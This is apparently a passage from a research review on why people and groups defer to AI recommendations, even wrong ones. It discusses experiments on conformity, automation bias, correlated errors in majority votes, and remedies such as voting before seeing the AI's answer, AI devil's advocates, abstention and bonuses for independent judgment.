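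Individual comments were mixed. One person wrote, "When the AI panels formed a majority, I felt I had to go along." Another described the majority as a voting result and changed their answer because of it.

To test whether normative influence depends on an advisor seeming human, the researchers gave 88 more people panels of three AI systems with photographs of faces, personal names and a conversational tone. People noticed the difference in a separate check, but the human-like panels did not significantly increase deference on any task. On the income task, people switched in 63% of disagreements, compared with 64% for the plain panels, and reported more control over their decisions than people with the plain panels did. With about 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

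### Following an AI on tasks that need no advice

*Turning Off Your Better Judgment* (Liel and Zalmanson, 2025) tested AI advice on tasks about as easy as Asch's. In four studies, 1,445 online workers sorted images, a task people could do perfectly without help. Many still followed an AI's recommendation when it was wrong.

In an earlier version of the work, *Turning Off Your Better Judgement*, Liel and Zalmanson (2023) ran three studies with 1,085 workers and found that people followed wrong recommendations in 8.8% to 26.5% of tasks. The upper figure is close to the 25% of trials on which Deutsch and Gerard's students copied three other people in the room while the lines were in full view. The tasks were different, but it is striking that a label on a screen could have nearly as much influence as three people in the room.

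The workers also followed algorithmic recommendations more often than identical ones attributed to humans. The researchers' first report, *What If an AI Told You That 2 + 2 Is 5?* (2020), had found that misleading AI advice was persuasive even compared with advice attributed to a crowd.

In their 2025 paper, Liel and Zalmanson propose that people over-rely on AI partly for normative reasons. They measured how uncomfortable people felt about disagreeing with the AI and found that this discomfort accounted for part of the over-reliance. They attribute the pressure to agree to the legitimacy that workplaces and society give to algorithms. People can feel this pressure without caring whether the AI likes them. An online worker may see the recommendation as what the employer expects and worry that contradicting it will look like poor work. The locum could feel the same about software that his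 hospital has approved.

But discomfort about disagreeing is not always a social reaction. A person who suspects they have misunderstood the task will also feel uncomfortable when an AI contradicts them, because they think it might be right. Liel and Zalmanson measured discomfort but did not vary it experimentally, so they cannot fully separate social discomfort from this self-doubt. The Psychonomic Society's *People conform*, an article about an earlier experiment by Weger and colleagues, describes how an obvious error could lead to such doubts. People think of computers as experts in arithmetic, so if one returned 5 for 2 + 2, they might be tempted to think it somehow knew better.

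People followed the AI less when they thought their decisions had a large effect on real life. Baron and colleagues found the same for human majorities on their easy face-recognition task. If participants had mainly been unsure of the right answer, higher stakes might have made them copy the AI more, as happened with human majorities on Baron's difficult task. The decline is therefore some evidence of a motive other than accuracy. It could also mean that people had been accepting the AI's answers to save effort, and looked properly once the effort seemed worthwhile. Both explanations fit the task, which people can do perfectly when they try.

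### Whether people follow humans or AI more

Liel and Zalmanson's workers conformed more to AI than to humans, while Zhong and colleagues' participants gave human advice slightly more weight. Earlier work had shown that people's preference between AI and human advice depends on the circumstances. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, found that people generally relied more on advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. This preference weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, or had expertise in forecasting.

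The type of task could explain the disagreement, since people may trust AI with measurements and humans with interpretation. Lee, Oh and Jeong (2026) tested this in *Conforming to AI vs. humans* with 354 adults in South Korea. Participants made eight judgments on a ten-point scale, saw four similar opinions about each and then judged again. Some judgments were objective, such as the number of blue shapes in a picture, and others were subjective, such as the personality of someone in a photograph. Everyone saw the same opinions, but about half the participants saw them beside common Korean names and the rest saw them beside the names and logos of well-known AI services.

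Lee and colleagues measured how far people moved towards the average of the four opinions, M:

conformity = (|first answer − M| − |final answer − M|) / (|first answer − M| + |final answer − M|)

Someone who starts 4 points away from the group and finishes 2 points away scores (4 − 2)/(4 + 2), or 0.33. Attributing the opinions to AI raised the score by about 0.05 (p = 0.010). For that person, this would mean finishing about 0.2 points closer to the group, so the effect is small. The effect remained after the researchers controlled for participants' ratings of the opinions' credibility.

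People conformed less on subjective judgments, whoever gave the opinions. The advantage of AI did not depend significantly on whether the task was objective or subjective (p = 0.238). Within narrower categories, the researchers found a significant advantage for AI only in counting shapes, not in estimating arm length or stride. This resembles Bogert's results, in which people preferred an algorithm for counting crowds but not for writing captions. But the comparison of narrower categories was exploratory, and the main test gives no good evidence that task type explains why studies disagree.

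Lee and colleagues also asked participants how often other people ignored or excluded them. Participants who felt more excluded conformed less to AI (p = 0.003), but exclusion had no detectable relationship with conformity to humans (p = 0.949). Loneliness showed the same pattern. These results are unexpected if people conform in order to belong, because those who feel left out might then conform more, at least to other humans.

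Lee and colleagues suggest that excluded people have less reason to go along with AI because it cannot offer the acceptance they want. On this reading, people treat AI more as a source of information than as company. But a desire for acceptance would also predict that excluded participants conform more to humans, and they did not. Lee and colleagues reply that a name and an icon on a website offered little prospect of friendship. The study also relied on participants' reports of exclusion in their lives rather than manipulating it, so excluded participants may have differed in other ways, such as how much they trusted technology companies. Lee and colleagues accept that their design cannot clearly separate conformity from ordinary advice-taking.

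All these experiments compare humans with AI systems, but in many workplaces people hear from both, and the advice may match. Smith and van Wagoner, in *Navigating AI Convergence in Human–Artificial Intelligence Teams*, report four experiments with about 1,100 participants who compared faces or screened job applicants. In the first, for instance, participants played a security officer deciding whether the person at the door was the employee in a stored photograph. People's decisions matched the AI's more often when a human teammate agreed with the AI than when the teammate disagreed. The researchers added this hypothesis after reviewers' comments and had not registered it in advance.

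People can agree with an AI without being influenced by it. A security officer who always copies her human colleague, for example, will agree with the AI whenever the colleague does. The comparison also does not show whether a human's agreement makes an AI more persuasive or a human's disagreement makes it less so. To tell these apart, researchers need a group that sees only the AI's advice. In Lu, Wang and Yin's experiment on film reviews, which had such a group, a peer's agreement did not make the AI more persuasive.

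## When a whole group consults the same AI

All five clinicians in the hospital example signed the same diagnosis. The emergency physician and the night registrar accepted the software's answer directly, while the resident and the locum went along with colleagues who had already signed. A group can therefore defer to an AI because each member follows it separately, or because a few members follow it and the rest follow them. Either way, the members' mistakes become more alike, which reduces the group's advantage over a single person, since that advantage depends on members making different mistakes.

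### Correlated error in a five-person vote

Suppose five people vote on a yes-or-no question and the majority decides. If each is right with probability p and their errors are independent, the probability that the majority is right is

M(p) = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

The three terms are the chances that exactly three, exactly four and all five members are right. If each member is right 70% of the time, the terms are 0.309, 0.360 and 0.168, so the group is right 83.7% of the time.

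All five members now consult the same AI, which is right 80% of the time and makes errors independent of theirs. On each question, each member adopts the AI's answer with probability 0.5 and otherwise relies on their own judgment.

- If the AI is right, a member can be right by adopting its answer (0.5) or by judging correctly (0.5 × 0.7). That makes 0.85, and M(0.85) is 0.973.
- If the AI is wrong, a member can be right only by judging correctly. That has probability 0.35, and M(0.35) is 0.235.
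- The AI is right in 80% of cases, so each member is right with probability 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.35, or 75%. The group is right with probability 0.8 × 0.973 + 0.2 × 0.235, or 82.6%.

The group has become slightly less accurate even though every member has become more accurate. The table shows the same calculation for other levels of deference.

| Chance that each member adopts the AI's answer | Each member is right | Group is right when the AI is right | Group is right when the AI is wrong | Group is right overall |
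|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 83.7% | 83.7% | 83.7% |
| 20% | 72% | 90.7% | 61.1% | 84.8% |
| 50% | 75% | 97.3% | 23.5% | 82.6% |
| 80% | 78% | 99.8% | 2.2% | 80.3% |
| 100% | 80% | 100% | 0% | 80.0% |

The group loses accuracy because its members' errors are correlated. If five people were each right 75% of the time and made independent mistakes, their majority answer would be right 89.6% of the time. The improvement in individual accuracy therefore raises the group's accuracy by about 6 percentage points, but sharing the AI's mistakes lowers it by about 7.

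In this example, a little deference helps, and the group does worse than it would without the AI only when members defer about 40% of the time or more. This loss also depends on the AI being less accurate than the five people together. If the AI were right 90% of the time, a group that deferred half the time would be right about 90% of the time, well above the 83.7% it would reach without the AI, even though its members would still share the AI's errors.

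Adding members does not solve the problem. When the AI is wrong, a member who defers with probability d is right with probability 0.7 × (1 − d), which is below one half once d exceeds about 29%. Above that rate, making the group larger makes it more likely to be wrong when the AI is wrong. A very large group of independent voters would almost always be right, but if each member deferred half the time, the group would be right only when the AI was, which is 80% of the time.

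So far the members have ignored one another. Suppose instead that one member speaks first and each of the other four repeats that answer half the time, regardless of their own opinion. The first speaker is no more accurate than anyone else, so copying doesn't change each member's accuracy, but it does make the group less accurate.

| | Members judge separately | Others copy the first speaker half the time |
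|---|---|---|
| Nobody consults the AI | 83.7% | 73.0% |
| Each adopts the AI's answer half the time | 82.6% | 76.9% |

Consulting the same AI improves the judgment of a group whose members copy one another. Such a group has already lost most of the benefit of independent judgment, so it gains more from better individual answers than it loses from shared mistakes. For example, a committee that always agrees with its chair may be at less risk from a shared AI than one whose members think for themselves.

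### Simulated teams of drone operators

Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception*, tested what happens to a majority vote when everyone sees the same wrong cue. Seventeen people wore virtual-reality headsets that showed the view from a drone. As each object came into view, a marker appeared over it, red if the AI classified it as a target and blue if it did not. Participants had two and a half seconds to press a button with their own classification, and then rated their confidence. The researchers told them that the AI was not perfect and that they should make their own decision.

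The participants worked alone. The researchers later formed teams by combining individual responses to the same object. They used every possible group of two, four, six or eight people and broke tied votes at random. They reported team accuracy only for the high-workload trials, which took place in simulated darkness.

| High-workload trials | Majority of two | Majority of eight |
|---|---|---|
| AI's cue was correct | 91.7% | 99.0% |
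| AI's cue was wrong | 46.5% | 42.7% |
| All trials | 84.5% | 89.4% |

Teams of eight were almost always right when the AI's cues were correct, but did worse than guessing when the cues were wrong. The average individual was right on 43.5% of the trials with wrong cues, so having eight people vote gave practically no protection against the AI's mistakes.

The fall from 46.5% to 42.7% is weaker evidence that larger teams do worse. With random tie-breaking, a pair should be as accurate as its average member, which would be 43.5%. The researchers don't explain why their pairs did better, but the way they counted missed responses may be part of the reason. Over all trials, however, larger teams did better, because the cue was right about 83% of the time, judging by the table's three rows.

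Participants in this experiment could not copy each other because they never learned what the others had chosen. The results therefore concern people who follow an AI separately, as in the first version of the five-person example. Baker and colleagues argue that separate voting resembles real remote operations, in which people may contribute to a joint decision without meeting. That may be true of some drone teams, but not of clinicians on a ward, who talk to each other.

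Listening to whoever is most confident, as a real group might do to reduce errors, would have helped only a little in this experiment. When Baker and colleagues weighted each vote by the person's stated confidence, teams of eight were right on 54.4% of the trials with wrong cues. Even people who reported very high confidence were right only about 58% of the time.

The researchers also recorded electrical activity from participants' scalps. On trials where people gave the AI's wrong answer, their early brain responses still differed between targets and non-targets. Baker and colleagues infer that participants had registered the object correctly and that the cue influenced a later stage of the decision. But this interpretation rests on data from 17 people, and an algorithm may detect a signal in someone's brain that the person could not have used.

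The role of cognitive load is harder to assess. Baker and colleagues also ran a low-workload version in simulated daylight, and participants were faster and more accurate in it. However, the paper does not report how accurate low-workload teams were when they saw wrong cues, so readers cannot tell whether load made people follow the AI's mistakes. The high-workload version also used poor light rather than extra tasks, which is closer to making the task more difficult than to increasing workload.

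All of the more than 11.7 million simulated decisions come from the same 17 people and about 300 objects, so there is less evidence than that number may suggest. Roughly half of the objects were seen in the dark. If the AI was wrong on 17% of the dark trials, the figures for wrong cues depend on only about 25 objects.

### Cues that arrive late

Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2026), in *The Timing Dependencies of Trust*, used the same task to test whether a cue's timing matters. All trials now took place in darkness. In some blocks, the AI coloured the marker immediately and was right 78% of the time. In others, it took roughly 0.9 to 1.6 seconds and was right 90% of the time.

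| AI's cue was wrong | Average individual | Team of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Fast, less accurate AI | 50.2% | 74.2% |
| Slow, more accurate AI | 61.1% | 100.0% |

Baker and colleagues conclude that an immediate cue produces blind compliance, while a delay lets people form their own impression first. This fits the evidence that people defer more when they see advice before committing to an answer. People who have looked for themselves should also be less likely to make the same mistakes as each other, so a team could correct more of them.

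It is unclear whether timing caused the difference, because the slow AI was also more accurate. Participants followed it less closely, although its accuracy might have been expected to make them follow it more closely, including when it was wrong. The delay is therefore a plausible explanation, but an experiment would have to vary speed and accuracy separately to confirm it.

The teams also did better than independent mistakes alone can explain. If eight people were each right 61.1% of the time and made independent mistakes, a simple majority of them would be right about 73% of the time, but the team result was 100%. If each were right 50.2% of the time, a majority would do little better than chance, but the team result was 74%. The researchers gave faster responses more weight in these votes, which may explain part of the difference and means that the figures are not comparable with the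 simple majorities in the 2025 paper. The small number of wrong cues may explain more, since the slow AI would have been wrong on only about 15 of its roughly 150 trials.

The follow-up may not be an independent test either, because both papers describe 17 participants, ten of them women, with the same mean age and spread of ages. The 2026 paper also has no low-workload condition, so the effect of workload on these simulated teams remains unknown.

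### Two-person aircrews

In the drone experiments, nobody could point out an AI's mistake to a teammate. Aviation researchers had tested whether a second person helps in this way about 25 years earlier. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on work with Kathleen Mosier, describes an experiment in which 144 students flew a simulated aircraft, 48 alone and 96 in pairs. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000) addressed the same question in an aviation journal.

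The pilot used a joystick to keep a moving circle centred, watched a set of gauges and pressed a button when the aircraft passed certain points on a map. An automated aid announced most of the events that needed a response. It failed to announce six events, which the crew could then miss (an error of omission), and made six recommendations that the gauges or map contradicted, which the crew could wrongly follow (an error of commission). Participants knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

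Crews missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed an average of 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. A second crew member made no significant difference to either number.

An earlier experiment in the same report shows that the aid caused most of the omissions. Of 80 students who flew alone, those with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of six unannounced events, while those without it missed 0.18. The aid was still useful overall, since students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of 100 events, compared with 84 for the others.

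If two people had watched the instruments independently, the pair would have missed an event only when both missed it. Two people who each miss 40% of such events alone would together miss only 16%. An improvement that large should have shown up in a comparison of 96 crews. No improvement was found, which suggests that the second person either wasn't watching much or was missing the same events as the first.

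One possible reason is that both students waited for the aid to announce events, just as members of the five-person group share the AI's mistakes. Another is that each may have left the checking to the other. Skitka cites earlier research in which people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors detecting brief flashes on a screen as people working alone.

The co-pilots also had limited opportunity to help. They had to solve 75 multiplication problems, which represented a real co-pilot's other duties, and only the pilot could press the buttons. To correct a mistake, a co-pilot had to look up from the arithmetic, notice it and tell the pilot in time. The experiment shows that a busy second person does not reliably catch an automated aid's mistakes, but it does not show that someone whose only job was to check would be equally ineffective.

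Skitka reports that a companion study with professional pilots also found automation bias in two-person crews. No pilots flew alone in that study, so it cannot show whether crews make fewer of these errors than individuals do.

### Groups that discuss the AI's answer

*Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared 93 people who decided alone with 92 groups of two or three, who had to discuss each case in a chatroom and agree. The participants, all online workers, predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. They saw each defendant's age, race, criminal record and current charge, along with a prediction from COMPAS, a commercial algorithm that courts in several American states have used. Each participant received a bonus for every correct decision.

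| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision matched the AI's prediction | 60% | 73% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 53% | 68% |
| Rejected the AI when it was right | 37% | 24% |
| Final accuracy | 55.3% | 57.8% |

Groups followed the AI significantly more than individuals did, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Discussion therefore did not, on balance, correct the AI's errors. Groups and individuals did not differ significantly in accuracy (p = 0.452).

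The two changes nearly cancelled out because the AI was right only about 57% of the time on the cases that the researchers had selected, so the groups' greater deference brought almost no benefit. Had the AI been right 80% of the time, the same changes in behaviour would have raised accuracy by about 7 points.

Something about deciding together probably made the groups more deferential to the AI. They followed its wrong advice 68% of the time, which is more than majority voting alone would explain. A majority vote exaggerates whatever most people already do, so a group can follow an AI more often than its members would, even if nobody changes their mind. But that effect is small here. If three people each followed wrong advice 53% of the time, independently and equally often on every case, a majority of them would follow it about 54% of the time.

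In the chat logs, the first message always came from a "risk analysis bot" that gave the AI's prediction, and many groups began by saying whether they agreed with it. Some participants cited the AI to support their own opinion. Others used it to end a disagreement, including one who wrote, "Well I guess since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine."

Using the AI as a tiebreaker could greatly increase deference by itself. Suppose two people would each follow wrong advice 53% of the time when deciding alone. If they let the AI settle every disagreement, they reject its advice only when both would have rejected it alone, which happens 22% of the time, so they follow it the other 78%. The groups' actual rate of 68% is what one might expect if they settled some disagreements this way and argued out the rest. In such a group, the person who doubts the AI may end up no more convinced than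 at the start. They give way because the group has to agree on something, and accepting the AI's advice means that neither person has to give in to the other.

An AI can be a good tiebreaker if people have first judged the case without it. In the five-person example, members who vote independently are right by at least 4 to 1 in 52.8% of cases and split 3 to 2 either way in 44.1%. If they use the AI's answer only to settle the close votes, it settles 80% of them correctly, and the group is right 88.1% of the time, more often than either the AI or the members alone. Chiang's participants saw the AI's prediction before they began to disagree, so it may have influenced both their opinions and how they resolved their differences.

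Participants in groups did not record their own answers before the discussion, so the experiment cannot show how many followed the AI directly and how many followed a teammate. Assignment to a group or to working alone was not entirely random. Of the 93 people who worked alone, 22 were originally meant for a group but waited too long for others to join. The researchers also removed inactive people from groups, which may have left the groups with more engaged participants.

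Deciding together had some advantages. When groups rejected a wrong prediction, their members were more confident in the decision than individuals were (4.09 versus 3.81 on a five-point scale). Groups were also about equally accurate for Black and white defendants (56.9% and 58.7%), while individuals were 14 percentage points less accurate for Black defendants. However, Chiang and colleagues found no significant difference between groups and individuals on several other measures of fairness.

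They also looked at whether groups relied on the AI less when their members tended to judge cases differently. They measured these differences by calculating how much a defendant's race and the seriousness of the charge had affected the predictions each person made without the AI several days earlier. More diverse groups relied less on the AI, but their decisions were no more accurate or fair. Different views can therefore reduce deference without helping a group recognise which of the AI's answers are wrong. A peer's second opinion had a similar effect, making people reject good and bad recommendations alike.

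More recent field evidence leaves open whether teamwork improves the use of AI. *Better Together?* (2025) describes an experiment with an algorithm in child protection, where staff make decisions in teams. The researchers think teamwork may have contributed to the tool's success, and they cite research by Patel and colleagues in which groups with AI support made better decisions than individuals. But they could not directly compare teams with individuals in their experiment. Child-protection staff also know far more about their cases than Chiang's online workers knew about the defendants, so they have more to tell one another when they disagree with an algorithm.

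### How an AI's influence spreads in conversation

An AI can take part in a group's discussion without dominating it. In *Competent but Rigid* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2023), ten pairs of English teachers each ranked three student essays with an AI that had an equal vote. A real model produced the AI's scores, while a hidden researcher controlled when it spoke. The teachers valued its opinion and thought it could make the decision more objective, but it remained a secondary member because it could not follow the discussion or respond to new arguments.

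The teachers spent 15 minutes reading and ranking the essays before they heard anyone else's ranking, which probably made them less dependent on the AI than Chiang's participants, who saw its prediction with each case. They were also experts in the task. The study of teachers was small and qualitative, and it did not measure how often the groups adopted the AI's mistakes. Zheng and colleagues cite much earlier research by Foster and Coovert, who found that a simulated agent's recommendations significantly influenced groups of students whether or not the recommendations were true.

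An AI can also affect a conversation after people have stopped using it. In *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams*, Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova (2024) had people answer customer complaints with help from ChatGPT, which they instructed to be empathetic with some participants and formal with others. Each participant then talked about the task in person with a human interviewer. The AI's language carried over into what they said, beyond the vocabulary anyone would have picked up from the task itself.

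In a second experiment, teams of three or four solved a problem with an AI that spoke aloud. The researchers varied how helpful the AI was and how human its voice sounded. They report that it affected the words team members used with each other, the subjects they paid attention to and how they understood the task. These effects appeared even when the AI was of limited use or people said they did not trust it.

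This is evidence that an AI's influence can pass from one person to another, but it doesn't show that the AI's mistakes spread too. Riedl and colleagues measured language, attention and shared understanding. They didn't measure whether teammates adopted each other's wrong answers, and people could easily borrow an AI's phrase for a problem and still reject its solution.

Even so, borrowed language could make it harder to avoid counting the same advice twice. A doctor might ask two colleagues who agree on a diagnosis whether they got it from the software. They could honestly answer that they had made up their own minds if the software only drew their attention to a shadow on the film or supplied the word they now use for it.

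## Ways to reduce unwarranted deference

Doctors may not know whether the software influenced them, so a hospital could have them record their opinions before they see the software's answer. The resident's and the locum's own readings would then be on file. The night registrar would also have to open the film, but this would take time from his nine other patients.

A good remedy makes people follow wrong advice less often without making them reject correct advice. Switching off a hospital's recommendation software would stop staff from following its wrong recommendations, but they would also lose the benefit of its correct ones.

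### Answering before seeing other answers

In Deutsch and Gerard's experiment, students who wrote down their own answer first copied the majority much less. But the majority was wrong on every trial counted, so the experiment doesn't show whether students who wrote first would also have ignored a correct majority.

Hiding other people's choices also keeps group members from copying each other, but not from copying the AI's mistakes. The drone operators never saw each other's answers and still made the same mistakes as the AI.

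Colleagues' opinions are useful evidence, so they shouldn't be hidden permanently. The resident could record his own reading and then see the three signatures, ideally with a note of which colleagues had answered before they saw the software's recommendation.

Group members can avoid copying the AI or one another by voting privately before they see the AI's answer and consulting it only when the vote is close. Suppose again that five members are each right 70% of the time, the AI is right 80% of the time, and all six make independent errors. The group adopts the AI's answer if the vote is 3 to 2 and keeps the majority's answer otherwise.

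- At least four members are right with probability 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵, or 0.528.
- The vote is 3 to 2 in either direction with probability 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 10 × 0.7² × 0.3³, or 0.441. The AI settles 80% of these cases correctly, which adds 0.353.
- The group is therefore right with probability 0.528 + 0.353, or 88.1%. In 3.1% of cases, at least four members agree on the wrong answer and never consult the AI.

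| How the group uses the AI | Right when the AI is right | Right when the AI is wrong | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 83.7% | 83.7% | 83.7% |
| Each member adopts its answer half the time | 97.3% | 23.5% | 82.6% |
| Members vote first and the AI settles 3-to-2 votes | 96.9% | 52.8% | 88.1% |

Voting first more than doubles the group's chance of deciding correctly when the recommendation is wrong, and barely lowers it when the recommendation is right. Bayes' rule explains why the AI should settle only the closest votes. Each vote multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3, so a margin of one vote gives odds of 2.3 to 1, and a margin of three gives 12.7 to 1. The AI's answer carries odds of 4 to 1, which is enough to overturn a margin of one but not three.

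The gain depends on the members and the AI making errors independently. Suppose half the cases are easy, with members right 90% of the time and the AI 95%, and half are hard, with members right 50% of the time and the AI 65%. The averages are still 70% and 80%, but everyone now tends to be wrong on the same cases. The same rule gets 99.5% of the easy cases and 59.4% of the hard ones right, or 79.5% overall, which is slightly worse than following the AI. The method also requires five people to read every film, which a busy ward may not have time for.

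### Assigning someone to disagree

A devil's advocate argues against the prevailing view whatever they privately believe. The role could give someone like the locum permission to object. But because a devil's advocate would object whether the view was right or wrong, the objection itself is not evidence either way. It can help only by making people look at the case again. (The AI systems that dissented in panels of three were different, since each disagreed on the basis of its own prediction.)

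People who play devil's advocate may argue weakly for a position they don't hold, or worry that the group will stop accepting them. *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) therefore gave the role to a chatbot based on the language model GPT-3.5. The analysis covered 350 online workers in 120 groups. Each person predicted whether a criminal defendant would reoffend within two years, saw an AI's prediction, discussed the case in a chat and then voted.

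Some groups had no devil's advocate. In the others, the chatbot played that role, arguing against either the AI's recommendation or the majority's first opinion. It either posted three short criticisms at the start or replied to people throughout the discussion.

Only the version of the chatbot that argued against the AI and replied throughout made groups significantly more accurate than groups without a chatbot. The gain was 0.135 standard deviations on a measure adjusted for case difficulty (p = 0.047). The researchers compared four versions on three outcomes, so a single result this close to the usual threshold of 0.05 could easily be due to chance. No version significantly reduced how often groups followed wrong recommendations. Groups that saw only opening criticisms of the AI seemed to follow its correct recommendations slightly more often (p = 0.062), an unexpected effect of criticizing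 the AI.

The chatbot was least reliable in the cases where groups most needed its help, those the AI was most likely to get wrong. Chiang and colleagues had deliberately trained the AI without Black defendants who had few prior offences, and its recommendations were right for only 37.5% of such defendants, compared with 62.5% of the others. The chatbot improved accuracy mainly for these other defendants. The researchers had told the chatbot what the AI recommended but not how they had trained it, and they suggest that telling it about the training might make its criticism more useful.

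Arguing against the majority had no significant effect. Every participant had made a private prediction before the discussion, so there may have been little copying left to prevent. The experiment can't show how much the private predictions helped, because all the groups made them.

Members of the groups that became more accurate rated their own performance lower than people in any other condition did. They also rated their teammates' information as less useful than people without a chatbot did (3.82 versus 4.41 out of 5). Chiang and colleagues suspect that constant argument made the discussion uncomfortable.

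A more recent study, *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), found similarly mixed reactions. A junior group member said that an AI devil's advocate had made them feel less alone in disagreeing. Another thought that if the outcome was the same, it would be better to decide without the AI because that took less energy.

Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Learner Agency in Implicit Human–AI Collaboration*, tested AI teammates without telling participants that these teammates were AI. They put 224 university students into 97 groups, which had ten minutes to invent a science-fiction film plot by text chat. Some groups had three students, and others had two students and an AI instructed either to support the students' ideas or to challenge them.

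The contrarian AI lowered students' satisfaction with the team and their psychological safety, or how comfortable they felt taking social risks in the group. Compared with a random student from the contrarian groups, a random student from the human-only groups would be about 41 percentage points more likely to report greater safety than to report less. Groups with a supportive AI showed no such drop, so having one fewer human teammate does not explain it.

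Cognitive load did not differ significantly between the contrarian and human-only groups, but students with the contrarian AI reported more load from distractions and task design than those with the supportive AI. Jin and colleagues found that the contrarian groups more often challenged an idea and then combined it with others, but the plots their members later wrote alone improved no more than those from the other groups.

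These students had no recommendation to accept or reject, so the experiment did not measure deference, but it suggests one way assigned dissent could backfire. The locum signed because he felt uneasy about disagreeing with his team, and a teammate who challenged everything might make him even less willing to speak up.

### Lighter workloads and AI systems that abstain

If the registrar skipped the check because of his other patients, he needs more time, which a critic cannot give him. The obvious remedy is to give some of those patients to a colleague, or to set aside time for the films that most need it. No study seems to have directly tested whether taking tasks away from people reduces over-reliance. The closest evidence is Swaroop and colleagues' finding that time pressure increased over-reliance when people saw the AI's recommendation from the start. Their participants also kept hurrying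 after the timers were removed, so a quiet half-hour during a busy night may not change much.

An AI system that abstains, or withholds its answer when its confidence is low, can show the registrar which films need his time. It also gives him less wrong advice. Suppose the software is right on 80 of 100 films and can pick out 20 on which it does no better than guessing. If it always answers and the registrar accepts everything, 80 diagnoses are right. If it abstains on those 20 and he reads them himself with 70% accuracy, he gets 14 right where the software would have got 10, and the total rises to 84. He also follows 10 wrong recommendations instead of 20. If he is too rushed to do more than guess on these films, the total stays at about 80.

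Users' reactions to abstention also matter. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* reports a 2026 experiment in which 455 people made eight personal finance decisions. They chose an option, saw the AI's response and could then change their choice. The AI advised one group every time, but showed the other the message "No advice available" on two decisions, with instructions explaining that it would advise only when its input was likely to help. The researchers compared how often each group switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions, when both received advice.

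The effect depended on how highly people rated their own financial skills. The researchers counted the 115 people who rated themselves highest as having high perceived expertise.

| | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Advice accepted, high perceived expertise | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Advice accepted, lower perceived expertise | 73.4% | 68.1% |
| Cognitive burden out of 5, high perceived expertise | 2.64 | 2.14 |
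| Cognitive burden out of 5, lower perceived expertise | 2.81 | 2.81 |

The difference in how the two groups of users responded to abstention was significant (p = 0.016), although the fall among people with lower perceived expertise was not significant by itself. Confidence mattered more than competence, since the accuracy of people's first answers did not predict how abstention affected them. The researchers suggest that abstention spared confident users some effort, while less confident users lost the AI's help.

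Abstention seems to have prevented a decline in how often users accepted the AI's advice. Among confident users whose first answer was wrong, those who received advice every time accepted 57% of it at the start and 41% later. Those whose AI sometimes abstained accepted 61% at the start and 67% later. However, the researchers estimate that lower cognitive burden raised acceptance among confident users by only about 2.3 percentage points, so most of the 15-point difference between the two groups remains unexplained.

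In this experiment, abstention made confident users defer more. That was desirable because the AI's advice was always sound, and it fits the earlier argument that load can lead people who already have an answer to ignore advice. But the same users might also have accepted more wrong advice if the AI had given any. The AI also abstained at random, so the experiment did not test the main benefit a real system could offer, which is withholding the advice most likely to be wrong.

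### Requiring a first answer or a delay

People may accept a recommendation without thinking even when they have time to check it. Cognitive forcing is a way to make them think first, for example by asking for their own answer or making them wait for the AI's. In a 2021 experiment described by Chiang and colleagues, Buçinca and colleagues found that such measures made people think more carefully about an AI's recommendations and reduced over-reliance.

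Later tests support this, with some qualifications. Participants in Swaroop and colleagues' experiments over-relied less when they had to answer first, but in the second experiment the difference was significant only under time pressure. Requiring a first answer may therefore help most when people would otherwise be tempted to accept whatever is on the screen. The drone operators in Baker and colleagues' study resisted more wrong cues when the cues came late, but those cues also came from a more accurate AI.

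Swaroop and colleagues' over-reliance rates do not reveal whether people also used less of the good advice, and answering first took more time.

### Paying people to judge for themselves

Checking is less attractive if a person gets the same reward for accepting the AI's answer. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, express this in a model much like the earlier one for checking. A person who wants to maximise their own payoff accepts the AI's answer if

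AI's accuracy ≥ person's accuracy − effort / (reward for a right answer + penalty for a wrong one)

Suppose the reward and penalty add up to 10 and solving the problem takes effort worth 0.6. A person who would be right 85% of the time then accepts the answer of any AI that is right at least 79% of the time. This is sensible for the person but may be bad for someone else who is harmed by a mistake, such as a patient. A bonus for solving the problem correctly without the AI can raise the 79% threshold to the person's own accuracy of 85%. The bonus must equal the effort divided by the person's accuracy, which is about 0.71 here.

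The researchers tested such bonuses with 180 people, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images. Participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then either accepted that answer or classified the image themselves. Without a bonus, they earned 6 pence for each correct answer. With a flat bonus, they earned 3 pence, plus 3 more if they had classified the image themselves. With a targeted bonus, they earned 3 pence, plus 6 more if they had classified the image themselves and the AI had low confidence.

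| | No bonus | Flat bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer, images where humans do better | 22.1% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| Accepted the AI's answer, images where the AI does better | 73.4% | 29.7% | 52.3% |
| Accuracy, images where humans do better | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Accuracy, images where the AI does better | 81.4% | 84.1% | 87.1% |
| Accuracy overall | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
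| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

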